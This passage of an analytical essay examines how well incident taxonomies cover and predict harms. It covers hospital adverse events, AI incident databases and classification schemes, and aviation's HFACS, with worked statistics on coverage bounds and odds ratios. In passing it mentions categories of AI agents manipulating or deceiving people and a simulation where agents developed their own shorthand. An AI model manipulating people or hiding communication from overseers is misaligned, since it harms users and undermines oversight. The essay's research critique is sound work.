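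Falls made up less than 1 percent of the American events, compared with 16 percent of the incidents in the English case notes. Classen and colleagues counted only physical injuries that killed the patient or required extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital. Sari and colleagues also counted incidents that could have caused harm but didn't, which would include many falls. So the mix of event types can change with the definition of an event, even when both teams read charts.

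Even combined, reporting channels can still miss most adverse events. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, looked for 498 adverse events, identified by chart review, in the staff reports, complaints and legal claims of 14 Dutch hospitals. They found 18 (3.6 percent). Some of the affected patients appeared in those files, in 83 reports altogether, but most of these reports were about something other than the adverse event.

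### Why events go missing

*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* is a report by the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). HHS OIG had already identified harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. It traced those events through the hospitals' own systems and asked hospitals why they had missed particular ones. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the sample contained 266 events. Hospitals had missed 49 percent, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16 percent.

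For 46 percent of the missed events, staff didn't think that any harm had occurred, TechTarget reports. They regarded known complications and side effects as a normal part of care. They said that their system should have caught only 8 percent of these events. Much of the gap therefore came from narrow definitions, and the inspector general recommended that federal agencies create a shared taxonomy of patient harm. The agencies agreed, but HHS OIG lists the recommendation as unimplemented. Better categories could improve record coverage here, provided that staff use them when deciding what to report.

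Even fewer events reach outside databases. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, and that hospitals reported five of those 15. A researcher with access only to those external reports would have seen about 2 percent of the original 266 events.

HHS OIG estimated in an earlier review of patients discharged in October 2008 that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured 14 percent of events. The 94 events captured in the newer sample amount to 35 percent, but the auditors now also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance, so staff may not have become much better at reporting.

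### What a record without misfits can rule out

If every incident in a sample fits the taxonomy, some future ones may still not. Suppose that a share *p* of all events would fit no category. The chance that *n* randomly chosen events all fit is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest misfit rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

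The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is a 95 percent upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower.

For the 1,015 Dutch reports, the bound is 3/1,015, or about 0.3 percent, but nearly three-quarters of those were staff reports. For the 44 death reviews alone, the bound is 3/44, or nearly 7 percent. The study is therefore good evidence that ICPS can classify what staff report, but much weaker evidence that it can classify avoidable harm to patients who die. If a trial of 30 incidents found no misfits, the misfit rate could still be about 10 percent.

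A second tool estimates the chance that the next event will be of a type that nobody has recorded yet. It is called the Good–Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

chance that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / *n*

This works because we can treat each event in the record as if it had arrived last. That event would have been of a new type only if no other event in the record shared its type. The share of events that are the only one of their type is therefore a reasonable guess at how often the next event will be of a new type.

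In the Swedish software incidents, the original reports contained 41 issues, and two types of issue appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next issue would be of a new type is 2/41, or about 5 percent. After the manufacturers' investigations there were 37 issues and five such types, which raises the estimate to 5/37, or about 14 percent. The estimate rose because the same incidents were labelled differently. Staff had often recorded only the symptom, "no output", which accounted for 11 issues before the investigations and one afterwards. Another type, "software not accessible", appeared only once after the investigations because one of its two incidents had too little text to classify the second time. With so few incidents, the estimate can do little more than distinguish a small chance of new types from a large one.

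An incident can be the first of its type in the record and still fit a taxonomy. For example, the taxonomy that Jabin and colleagues used covers hardware faults, though none of their incidents involved one.

Coders also need to sort the events in "other" by type before using the Good–Turing estimate. In the American chart review, every named category contained at least three events. The estimate would be 26/393, or about 7 percent, if the 26 events in "other" were all of different types, and zero if they all belonged to a few recurring types.

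### When the next event isn't a random draw

Both tools assume that future events will resemble a random draw from the same source as the record. The Dutch hospital's data show how large the error can be when the source differs. None of the 904 items in its staff reports concerned waiting lists, so by the 3/*n* rule they should account for at most about 0.3 percent of items. In complaints to the same hospital in the same year, they accounted for 6.3 percent, about 19 times the bound. The bound was calculated correctly but applied only to what staff chose to report.

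The assumption can also fail over time. A record of manned flights, however long, could not have shown how often drones would lose their radio links. Clusters of related events are also a problem, because 50 reports about one faulty pump provide less evidence about coverage than 50 unrelated reports.

Sampling admissions at random, as Sari and colleagues did, comes closer to meeting the assumption than using whatever reports arrive. A hospital could review a few hundred random charts each year, classify the incidents, and calculate both figures from them. It should do the same for complaints, because a chart is unlikely to mention that staff did not listen to the patient.

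## Whether AI taxonomies cover AI incidents

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorts threats from AI into nine domains and reports that these domains cover all 133 AIID incidents reviewed, which dated from 30 May to 17 November 2025. Huwyler wants companies to use the domains to estimate what AI failures could cost them, and offers the list to auditors as a definitive checklist for completeness.

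Misuse accounted for 81 of the incidents (61 percent), unreliable outputs for 36 (27 percent) and supply chain for 7 (5 percent). The remaining nine were in the other six domains, which are poisoning (tampering with a model or its training data), privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, drift (a model getting worse as the world changes) and theft of intellectual property.

The misuse domain is too broad to be of much use to a safety team. It covers any use of AI for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes", so it includes both a scammer who clones a daughter's voice to fake a kidnapping and pupils who make nude images of a classmate. Huwyler's finer list of 53 sub-threats doesn't separate them either, because both would be classed as "deepfake generation". A bank might be able to stop the first and a school the second, but neither could pick out its own cases by searching for the category.

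### Coverage without discrimination

Because vague categories can cover almost anything, a coverage figure means little unless the developer also reports how well the categories separate the incidents. One simple measure is the chance that two incidents picked at random share a category:

chance of a shared category = sum over all categories of (share of incidents)²

Dividing 1 by this chance gives the "effective" number of categories, which is the number of equally full categories that would separate the incidents just as well. For Huwyler's figures, the chance is 0.61² + 0.27² + 0.05², plus a negligible amount for the other six domains, or about 0.45. The effective number is therefore 1/0.45, or about 2.2, so the nine domains separate these incidents about as well as two equally full ones would.

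Two other ways of sorting AIID incidents do better on this measure. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the AIID's incidents into MIT's seven domains when the database held 869. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, groups new incidents by theme every quarter, and his *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) used ten themes for the 148 added between May and July 2026.

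| | Categories | Share in the largest | Chance of a shared category | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huwyler | 9 | 61% | 45% | 2.2 |
| Rao and colleagues, using MIT's domains | 7 | 27% | 20% | 4.9 |
| Atherton | 10 | 18% | 12% | 8.2 |

The comparison is loose because the incidents come from different periods, and a taxonomy with one domain for misuse will look worse in a period with many deepfake scams. Atherton also chose the themes after seeing the incidents. An even spread doesn't by itself make a taxonomy good, since sorting incidents by day of the week would also spread them evenly. The measure can help identify a taxonomy that separates incidents too little, but readers still have to judge whether its distinctions matter.

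### What the 100 percent leaves open

Huwyler's result is weak even as a claim about coverage alone. Huwyler is the only author and reports no second coder, so the result depends on one person's view of what fits. Huwyler had also used the AIID to decide which sub-threats to prioritise, which gave the taxonomy an advantage on AIID incidents. The paper's two summaries of the outcome are also incompatible. In the methods section, unreliable outputs and biases are the most common failures, but in the results, misuse is the most common and the count for biases is low.

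An incident can also fit a domain but none of its sub-threats. The Kenwood false alarm, which entered the AIID during the same period, would probably count as an unreliable output, since the software reported a gun that didn't exist. But the five sub-threats in that domain are factual hallucination, source fabrication, logical inconsistency, incorrect summarisation and unsafe content generation, which mostly describe faults in generated text. Robotaxi crashes would be just as hard to place. A developer should therefore say at which level the incidents fit, because every incident could fit a domain while many fit no sub-threat.

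Even if independent coders had agreed with Huwyler about every incident, zero misfits among 133 incidents would still be compatible with a misfit rate of about 2 percent (3/133, by the 3/*n* rule). The AIID now adds more than 450 incidents a year, so at that rate about ten a year might fit no category. If the true rate were 1 percent, a sample of 133 would contain no misfits about a quarter of the time.

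### When other researchers needed new categories

Taxonomies tend to look less complete when someone other than the developer applies them to new material. Raji and colleagues based a taxonomy of AI failures on 283 reported incidents. Li and colleagues used it as the starting point for classifying 499 incidents involving generative AI, and found that it covered engineering failures but not the many cases where the problem was how people used the system. They added failure modes for use, which became the largest group with 301 failures, including 198 from malicious use. Design, development and release combined had 239.

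Their list of harms needed less revision. They merged two earlier harm taxonomies, took privacy harms from a third, and added only one harm they hadn't found in earlier work. They called it "overburdening ecosystems", and their example is the flood of AI-written submissions that led several magazines to close their online forms. Generative AI seems to have given people new ways to cause mostly familiar harms. If so, a taxonomy of harms may go out of date more slowly than a taxonomy of causes.

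GMF has the same gap as Raji's taxonomy, because it covers technical failures and a deepfake scam may not involve one. Paeth and colleagues point out that editors needn't apply GMF to such incidents. That is reasonable in a study of technical causes, but it also keeps incidents that don't fit GMF out of the labeled set. When they wrote, 188 of the more than 750 incidents in the database had GMF labels and 214 had CSET labels. A developer who reports coverage should calculate it over all the incidents, or say which ones were left out and why.

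MIT also has a taxonomy of safety measures, which groups 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 subcategories. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) compared this taxonomy with what companies and governments did after real incidents. They used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract responses from 6,893 news articles, and added nine subcategories for responses that didn't fit. Of the 23,994 labels in the final data, 9,629 belong to the new subcategories.

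Popchanovska and colleagues call this a 67 percent expansion, dividing the number of new labels by the number of old ones. The new subcategories account for 40 percent of all labels, which is the better estimate of how much the original taxonomy missed.

Part of the gap arises because the original taxonomy drew on safety frameworks. These recommend what companies ought to do, so they are unlikely to include denying responsibility, one of the new subcategories. Other new subcategories cover lawsuits, regulation and withdrawing a product. Denial arguably isn't a safety measure, and Popchanovska and colleagues describe it as a way to limit liability rather than reduce harm. Counting it makes the gap look larger. Counting articles instead of incidents may also distort the figure, since a lawsuit that fifty newspapers cover can add fifty legal labels. Because the nine new subcategories came from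 the same articles the study counted, it can't show whether they would cover responses to later incidents.

Li and colleagues' own taxonomy soon needed extending too. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used it to classify the risks of AI agents at work. They had a language model imagine 8,356 things that could go wrong in 2,078 job tasks, then added 222 real workplace incidents and 11 failures from an experiment with agents. They sorted all of these using Li's taxonomy and created new categories for recurring themes that didn't fit, ending with 15. They report that the 15 categories cover every imagined scenario, which is to be expected because they had extended the taxonomy to cover what didn't fit.

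One of the 15 categories, "geopolitical and security risks", came entirely from the real cases. None of the thousands of scenarios the language model produced belonged there, which shows that even a very long list of imagined risks can omit something that has already happened.

La Malfa and colleagues looked for their 15 categories in ten earlier classifications, including CSET's and MIT's. Discriminatory outcomes had a full match in nine of the ten, and physical risks in seven. Operational failures and strategic failures had no full match in any of them. Eight classifications left out operational failures entirely, and seven left out strategic failures. Manipulation by an AI agent had a full match in only two, because the others treated deception as something people do with AI or didn't include it.

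This comparison favours the new taxonomy because it checks only whether the ten other classifications cover its 15 categories. Almost any list of categories will include some that are missing from lists other people wrote for other purposes, and one of the ten deals only with speech generators. A fairer comparison would also count the categories in the ten classifications that have no match among the 15. For example, privacy and security is one of MIT's seven domains, but none of the 15 categories has privacy in its name.

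### Gaps that never show up as misfits

When a taxonomy lacks a category, cases that belong there may be sorted into other categories, so counting unclassified cases can miss the gap. Rao and colleagues collected the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documentation that accompanies AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. They had GPT-4o sort these risks using a taxonomy from Google DeepMind, which has no category for models that work badly. GPT-4o put more than 62 percent of the risks under "representation and toxicity harms".

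MIT's version of the taxonomy adds a category for system failures. With that version, GPT-4o put 44 percent of the risks under discrimination and toxicity and 37 percent under system failures. Someone who saw only the results without the added category might conclude that developers worried mainly about bias and that the taxonomy covered their worries well. A category can be overfull because another one is missing, so Huwyler's 81 cases of misuse are worth checking for the same problem.

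### What developers and researchers foresee

Rao and colleagues also compared the developers' risks with the 967 risks that MIT had gathered from researchers' publications and with the harms in the AIID.

| MIT domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
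| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers write mostly about faults in the model, which they can test for. They rarely mention malicious use, even though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15 percent of the incidents. These figures include duplicates, since developers often copy one another's model cards, but the main shares are about the same without them. A taxonomy based only on model cards would probably divide bias into many categories and cover fraud in just one, with little detail.

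The researchers come closer, with 17 percent against the AIID's 22 percent, and the real gap may be smaller. People labelled the researchers' risks, whereas GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it put 32 of the 967, about 3 percent, under malicious use when people had put them elsewhere. Similar errors on the incidents could explain much of the five-point gap, unless GPT-4o also put a similar number of malicious-use risks in other categories. The contrast between developers and incidents doesn't have this problem, because GPT-4o labelled both.

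Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18 percent of the risks researchers identify but only 4 percent of incidents. Rao and colleagues think it more likely that the AIID misses these harms than that researchers exaggerate them, because the harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. The way the AIID collects incidents also supports this explanation.

### What gets into the databases

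By the end of July 2026, the AIID's incident numbers had reached 1618. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives the number of reports behind the incidents as of May. The OECD's automated monitor is about ten times larger and had listed some 17,048 incidents and hazards by September 2026. One entry from that month describes a simulation study in which AI agents developed their own shorthand and nobody was harmed. Much of the difference in size may therefore come from what each database counts.

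The AIID depends mainly on news stories and other public documents. Anyone can submit a report, and volunteer editors review it. Editors also search for incidents themselves, and their interests affect what the database contains. In spring 2026, Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. As a result, 14 of the 25 incidents in that quarter's political influence operations group concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

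In the previous quarter's roundup, Atherton described similar searches of Balkan news sources, which found Croatian and Bulgarian scam videos from 2023 and 2024 that the database had missed. An incident covered only by a local-language newspaper can stay out of the record for years. Atherton calls the record "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality".

Companies know about many more failures than journalists do, but they have good reason not to disclose them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor explains that a company's written record of harms could become evidence against it in court. Many companies do collect similar information in complaints and bug reports, but they don't describe it as harm. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report only the most serious or safety-critical cases to the authorities.

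Funding also limits the record. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget, rising hosting costs and a search for sponsors among companies that sell AI governance and compliance services. Sponsors would get "direct input into the development of the database". There is no sign that sponsorship has affected which incidents editors accept, but the AIID should publish any changes sponsors request, since they sell products for managing AI risk.

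Li and colleagues expect these sources to over-report sensational and familiar harms, such as deepfake impersonations, and to under-report problems that people hide, such as unauthorised use of AI at work. A taxonomy that fits the AIID perfectly may therefore have been tested on few of these hidden problems.

### Harms that aren't events

When McGregor started the database in 2018, McGregor rejected "hazard" and "threat" as names for its entries because they didn't describe events. An incident happens at a particular time, so people can date and count it, but some harms build up gradually. Li and colleagues mention the loss of critical thinking and the effects of AI on the climate, which people can measure only over months or years. They found so few environmental harms in their 499 incidents that they left those harms off one of their charts.

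Workers' loss of skills shows how large the omission could be. "Capability erosion" was the second-largest category in La Malfa and colleagues' imagined scenarios, at 21 percent. It mostly covers people who gradually stop checking what an AI agent tells them. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that the figure describes a language model's output, not real workplaces. But if this harm is common, the AIID would be a poor place to look for it, because such a gradual change may never produce an event that a journalist could report.

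The AIID includes some slow or widespread harms. Paeth and colleagues describe an entry on YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. No individual viewer was clearly harmed, but the editors accepted the case as a possible harm to society. They also discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care.

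The editors also had to decide whether to count the scandal as one incident or as one for each family. That choice affects any coverage test, because if the scandal fitted none of a taxonomy's categories, it would count as either one misfit or a great many.

### A hold-out test on existing data

A hold-out test would measure coverage much better, and developers could run one without collecting new data. The AIID added 466 incidents in the year to July 2026, with 101 in August to October, 108 in November to January, 109 in February to April and 148 in May to July. Huwyler's taxonomy has been in print since November 2025, so anyone could already test it on the 257 incidents added from February to July 2026.

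The test would have five steps:

1. The developers publish a dated version of the categories, definitions and coding rules, and stop changing it.
2. They take every incident that the AIID adds over the next year, or a random sample. Some of these will describe older events. They are still new to the developers, but only events that happened after the freeze can show whether the taxonomy keeps up with the technology.
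3. At least two outsiders code each incident independently. They can answer "no category fits" or "not enough information".
4. The developers report the misfits, the share of incidents in the largest category, and the effective number of categories. They also report how often the coders agreed, including on which incidents were misfits.
5. They list every category or definition they would now change, and how many incidents each change affects. The revised version then needs a fresh set of incidents.

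If none of the 466 incidents were misfits, the 3/*n* bound would be about 0.6 percent. Coding them all twice would take a lot of work, since CSET took two years to annotate nearly 300. A random sample of 150 would be more manageable and, also with no misfits, would give a bound of 2 percent. In either case, the developers should repeat the calculation counting each cluster, such as the Kosovo videos, only once. The result would apply only to what reaches the AIID, so a taxonomy with no place for lost skills could still pass.

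The CSET, GMF and MIT teams don't appear to have published a test like this. Li and colleagues inadvertently came close when they applied an existing taxonomy to new incidents and described what they had to add, but they didn't report how many incidents didn't fit.

La Malfa and colleagues deliberately designed a closer test of coverage. They recruited 26 workers from five professional backgrounds, including software engineering, healthcare and finance. Each worker classified five scenarios with each of three taxonomies, giving 130 classifications per taxonomy. The scenarios came from a pool of invented cases and real incidents that the researchers had held out when building their taxonomy. Workers saw the taxonomies under neutral names and in random order, and could answer "no good fit".

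The success rates were 97.7 percent for the new taxonomy, 96.9 percent for MIT's and 96.2 percent for Li's. If success means the worker found a category that fitted, the best and worst differ by only two classifications out of 130, so coverage barely distinguishes the three taxonomies. It also doesn't show that 52 percent of the classifications with MIT's taxonomy went to a single category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations".

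The design still isn't a full hold-out test. The developers ran it themselves, using scenarios that came from the same kinds of source as the taxonomy and weren't incidents from a later year. Workers also drew their scenarios at random, so the study wasn't designed to measure whether two people would choose the same category for a given scenario.

La Malfa and colleagues had decided that Li's taxonomy needed new categories, but the workers found a category that fit about 125 times out of 130. Workers may accept a loose fit where a taxonomy developer would add a category. Outside coders should therefore say whether any category fits and rate how well the chosen one does.

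## Whether categories help to predict or prevent accidents

Safety researchers make four claims about accident categories: that some categories tend to occur together in the same accident, that near misses have the same causes as accidents, that category counts predict later accidents, and that acting on the categories reduces harm. Safety managers care most about the last two. Researchers can test the first more easily because they need only coded accident reports.

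### Categories that occur together

HFACS is based on the assumption that failures in management lead to poor supervision, which leads to poor conditions in the cockpit and then to errors. Li, Harris and Yu (2008) tested this in *Routes to failure*, using 41 accidents and serious incidents involving Taiwanese civil aircraft between 1999 and 2006. Two human factors specialists marked each of 18 categories as present or absent in each official report. Of the 68 possible pairs of categories on neighbouring levels of HFACS, 16 had a statistically significant link.

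The researchers measured the strength of each link with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (accidents with both × accidents with neither) / (accidents with only the first × accidents with only the second)

An odds ratio of 1 means no link. The odds ratio was over 10 between poor resource management and inadequate supervision, over 8 between inadequate supervision and poor crew coordination, and roughly 30 to 40 between poor crew coordination and three kinds of unsafe act. Li, Harris and Yu read these ratios as "times more likely", which overstates them. If supervision was inadequate in 90 percent of accidents with poor resource management and in 47 percent of the others, the odds ratio would be about 10, but inadequate supervision would be less than twice as likely.

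The links are still strong, and Li, Harris and Yu concluded that airlines would gain most by fixing problems at the top. That doesn't follow, because labels from the same report can occur together for reasons unrelated to cause.

Two problems can look related because some investigations are more thorough than others. Suppose half of all reports are thorough and half are brief. Poor supervision and poor coordination each appear in 90 percent of the thorough reports and 10 percent of the brief ones, and within each half the two problems are unrelated. In the whole set, 41 percent of reports mention both problems, 41 percent mention neither, 9 percent mention only poor supervision, and 9 percent mention only poor coordination. The odds ratio is (0.41 × 0.41) / (0.09 × 0.09), or about 21.

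The coders may also have contributed to the links between categories. Someone who has learned from HFACS that bad supervision leads to bad teamwork may look harder for bad supervision after finding bad teamwork. Li, Harris and Yu were struck by how closely the civil results matched earlier results from 523 Taiwanese air force accidents, but the same two specialists had coded both sets. The specialists had also trained together, and they settled their disagreements before anyone calculated the links. They disagreed often, since kappa exceeded 0.40 in only half of the categories.

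### What accident records leave out

The records also contain only accidents. Unsafe acts appeared in 85 percent of the 41 Taiwanese cases, but according to Peter Madsen, an airline safety researcher quoted by Newswise, someone makes a potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different definitions, but it suggests that an unsafe act does little to distinguish a flight that crashes from one that lands safely. Li, Harris and Yu warn readers not to apply their links outside accidents, because nobody knows how often poor supervision is followed by an uneventful flight.

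Looking only at accidents can even make one hazard appear to protect against another. ATSB's *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2010) analysed 2,025 Australian accidents from 1993 to 2003. Where investigators had recorded a maintenance problem, the odds of an unsafe act by the crew were 78 percent lower. Every accident needs some cause, and a broken part can be enough without an unsafe act by the crew, so the link presumably doesn't mean that bad maintenance makes pilots more careful.

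Suppose that maintenance faults and pilot errors each occur on one flight in a hundred, independently, and that either is enough to cause a crash. About half of all crashes would involve a pilot error, but among crashes with a maintenance fault, only one in a hundred would. A researcher with only the crash records would find a strong negative correlation between maintenance faults and pilot errors, even though they are unrelated across all flights.

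ATSB also calculated how much of the variation in each category its models could account for:

| What the model predicted | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| Poor organisational process | 35% |
| Inadequate supervision | 6% |
| Six preconditions, such as adverse mental states | 2–8% |
| Skill-based errors | 31% |
| Decision errors | 18% |
| Perceptual errors | 18% |

The links in the middle of the chain from management to cockpit look weak. The 35 percent at the top does little to offset this, because it depends on 16 cases of poor organisational process, and the odds ratio behind it could be anywhere from 72 to 745. But Australian investigators may have missed most of the management failures. They recorded poor organisational process 16 times in 2,025 accidents, while the Taiwanese study found it in 25 of 41. ATSB notes that many of its accidents never had a full investigation, which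 makes such causes harder to find. A safety office could therefore conclude that management failures matter or that they don't, depending on which country's files it used.

Harris and Li (2017), in *Using neural networks to predict HFACS unsafe acts*, applied a more flexible model, a neural network, to the same 523 air force accidents. It used the preconditions recorded for each accident to predict which unsafe acts the coders had recorded, and was right about 74 percent of the time. How good that is depends on how common each act was. In the Australian data, for example, coders recorded only 117 violations in 2,025 accidents, so a model that always predicted "no violation" would be right about 94 percent of the time.

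Even a perfect score would show only that someone who knows half of an accident report can guess the other half. A forecast has to use labels that coders assigned before the accident.

### Dekker's objection

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argued in 2001 that HFACS confuses categorising errors with analysing them. As Li, Harris and Yu summarise his argument, putting an error in a category does not explain what led to it or how to avoid it, and HFACS moves the error from the pilot to the managers without solving it.

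Li, Harris and Yu reply that Dekker wrote before anyone had much data on how the levels relate, and that several studies have since found statistical links between them. This answers the complaint that HFACS barely connects errors with working conditions, but not the complaint about explanation. A link between "inadequate supervision" and "crew resource mismanagement" only connects two labels, and someone still has to find out what the supervisors did.

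In one of Li, Harris and Yu's examples, a China Airlines jet broke up over the Taiwan Strait in 2002. Mechanics had repaired its tail 22 years earlier without following the repair manual, and the airline had no system for auditing such work and no handbook for its inspectors. Li, Harris and Yu code the last two failures as "resource management" and "organisational process". A reader needs the details of the accident, not just these codes, to see what to fix.

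Categories can still be useful without explaining anything. A health ministry can use a list of causes of death to count cancer deaths, even though the list doesn't explain cancer. Li, Harris and Yu also cite an argument that a fixed list makes investigators look in places they would otherwise skip, which is a better defence of HFACS than the statistical links. Dekker's objection is fair against a safety office that codes its accidents, draws a chart and goes no further. Researchers can check afterwards whether the chart led anyone to useful explanations.

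### Whether near misses have the same causes as accidents

Accidents are rare in a safe industry, so safety staff would like to learn from near misses instead. That works only if near misses and accidents have similar causes, an assumption known as the common cause hypothesis. H. W. Heinrich, who had worked mostly in insurance, proposed it in 1931 with very little evidence. Wright (2002) notes in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* that the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, by then with two co-authors, rejected the idea.

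Heinrich is also known for a triangle with many harmless events at the bottom and a few serious injuries at the top. Wright points out that people have confused the two ideas. For example, preventing paper cuts in an office won't prevent broken legs, even though there may be a thousand paper cuts for every broken leg.

To test the hypothesis properly, Wright coded 240 incidents from one British railway company and compared those that caused death or injury, those that caused only damage, and near misses. Wright found 750 causal factors of 21 kinds. Only three kinds differed significantly in frequency between the groups: training, procedures, and "knowledge-based" errors, which people make when they have to work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Wright called this qualified support for the hypothesis.

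"Qualified" is the right word, because a study of this size could easily miss real differences. If each group had 80 incidents, a factor could contribute to 26 of the injury cases and only 16 of the near misses, and the difference would still not be significant at the usual threshold. The three factors that did differ all concern what staff knew or had been told, so they may reflect one real difference rather than chance.

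The difference could also come from the sources. Some reports came from management inquiries, and others from drivers who spoke in confidence to CIRAS, the reporting system that Wright had helped to develop. Drivers may be more willing than managers to criticise the company's training. But the other 18 factors showed no clear difference despite the mixed sources, which is mildly encouraging.

*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) repeated the test on Dutch trains that had passed a red signal and found the same pattern of causes in near misses and accidents. This comparison is fairer in one way, since all the events began with the same mistake, but it leaves open whether the result holds for other kinds of accident.

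Two incidents can have the same causes but differ in how those causes combined. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) therefore defines the hypothesis in terms of similar networks of factors. This definition is closer to how accidents happen, but it requires analysts to draw the links between factors consistently, which the analysts who applied AcciMap to the Uber crash rarely did.

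A near miss can also reveal what prevented an accident. Wright's coding scheme includes codes for recovery as well as failure. A safety team that recorded only the causes of a near miss would not know which check had prevented the accident and needed protecting.

### Whether category counts foretell later accidents

Even if near misses and accidents share causes, a rise in near misses does not necessarily predict a rise in accidents. Testing whether it does requires comparing near-miss counts with accidents that happen later.

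In *Predictive models of safety based on audit findings* (2013), two people sorted the findings of maintenance audits at two airlines into the error categories of a version of HFACS written for audits. The researchers then used these categories to predict the airlines' later safety incidents, using more than six and a half years of monthly reports. They compared the predictions with two simpler ones, one based on the total number of audit findings and the other on past incidents alone.

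The categories gave the best predictions, but only with a neural network. The simpler predictions had some success, but much less. A standard regression on the same categories, which looks for steady relationships such as more incidents after more supervision failures, did not predict well at both airlines.

This is better evidence for HFACS than any link within accident reports, since the auditors didn't know which incidents would follow. But it comes from two airlines and only about 78 months of data, and a neural network can find patterns in a series that short which won't last. Because the simpler regression failed, a manager also couldn't get the forecast by looking at a chart of category counts. Another airline would need to run a hold-out test on its own later years before using the method.

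Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, studied whether airlines get safer after near misses. They used data on 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between airlines would not distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses that were obviously dangerous, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.

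Categories seem to affect whether people learn from near misses. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a recognised category that was already known to have caused accidents. Near misses outside such categories could be overlooked. In March 2000, for example, a Southwest Airlines jet landed too steeply and too fast at Burbank, California, went through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had used the same "slam dunk" approach there before without harm, so nobody had counted those landings as warnings.

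A category that helps prevent accidents can appear to predict them poorly. If an airline responds to a cluster of near misses by fixing the problem, fewer accidents will follow. A researcher who correlated near misses with accidents might then conclude that the category was useless. Studies of forecasting therefore need to record how people responded to the counts.

Counts also need a measure of how much activity there was. Georgetown University gives a month of data from four airports where radar had tracked aircraft on the ground. It counts the times when two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision, and also how often aircraft came near each other at all:

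| Airport | Near-collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near-collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York (Kennedy) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta has the most near-collisions and Memphis the fewest, but Memphis has by far the highest rate. Georgetown University puts Atlanta's rate 31 percent above Minneapolis's, but by its own figures Atlanta's rate is about 11 percent lower. The Memphis rate is based on only five events, so the underlying rate could be anything from about 10 to 71.

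No two aircraft collided on a taxiway at any of the four airports that month. The researchers ask whether a high number of near-collisions means that an airport is dangerous or that its controllers are skilled at keeping aircraft close together. Neither counts nor rates are enough to tell which.

### Whether acting on the categories reduces harm

Shappell and Wiegmann intended HFACS users to check whether a safety programme chosen from category counts made the targeted errors rarer, but none of the studies above did this.

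The airline study comes closest, because it compares safety before and after particular events. Part of the improvement after an airline's own accidents could be luck, since an unusually bad year is normally followed by a better one. But that would not explain why airlines also improved after other companies' accidents, or after obviously dangerous near misses but not other near misses. So the airlines probably learned something. The study doesn't show that coding the events helped, because a dangerous near miss would get attention even without a code.

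In healthcare, Bowditch and colleagues found little evidence in earlier research that investigating incidents reduces harm to patients. Their own study of 300 Australian investigations may help explain why. They rated every recommendation as strong, medium or weak. A strong recommendation changes the system instead of relying on people to behave differently, for instance by altering an electronic form so that only a senior doctor can change the criteria for an emergency call. A weak one tries to improve what people do, usually through training.

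Only 6 percent of the ratings were strong, while 51 percent were medium and 43 percent weak. Bowditch and colleagues attribute this to the investigators' focus on individuals. In 32 investigations, every contributing factor concerned people.

The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They counted factors and recommendations separately across all the reports and left it to later research to find which factors go with which recommendations. They could test the explanation with their existing data by checking whether the 32 investigations that blamed only people made weaker recommendations than the others.

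Their totals show a mismatch between contributing factors and recommendations in at least 54 of the 300 investigations. Of the 70 investigations that identified no contributing factors, 29 made no recommendations, but the other 41 recommended changes. Another 13 identified factors but recommended nothing. A better taxonomy of causes wouldn't have helped in those 54 cases.

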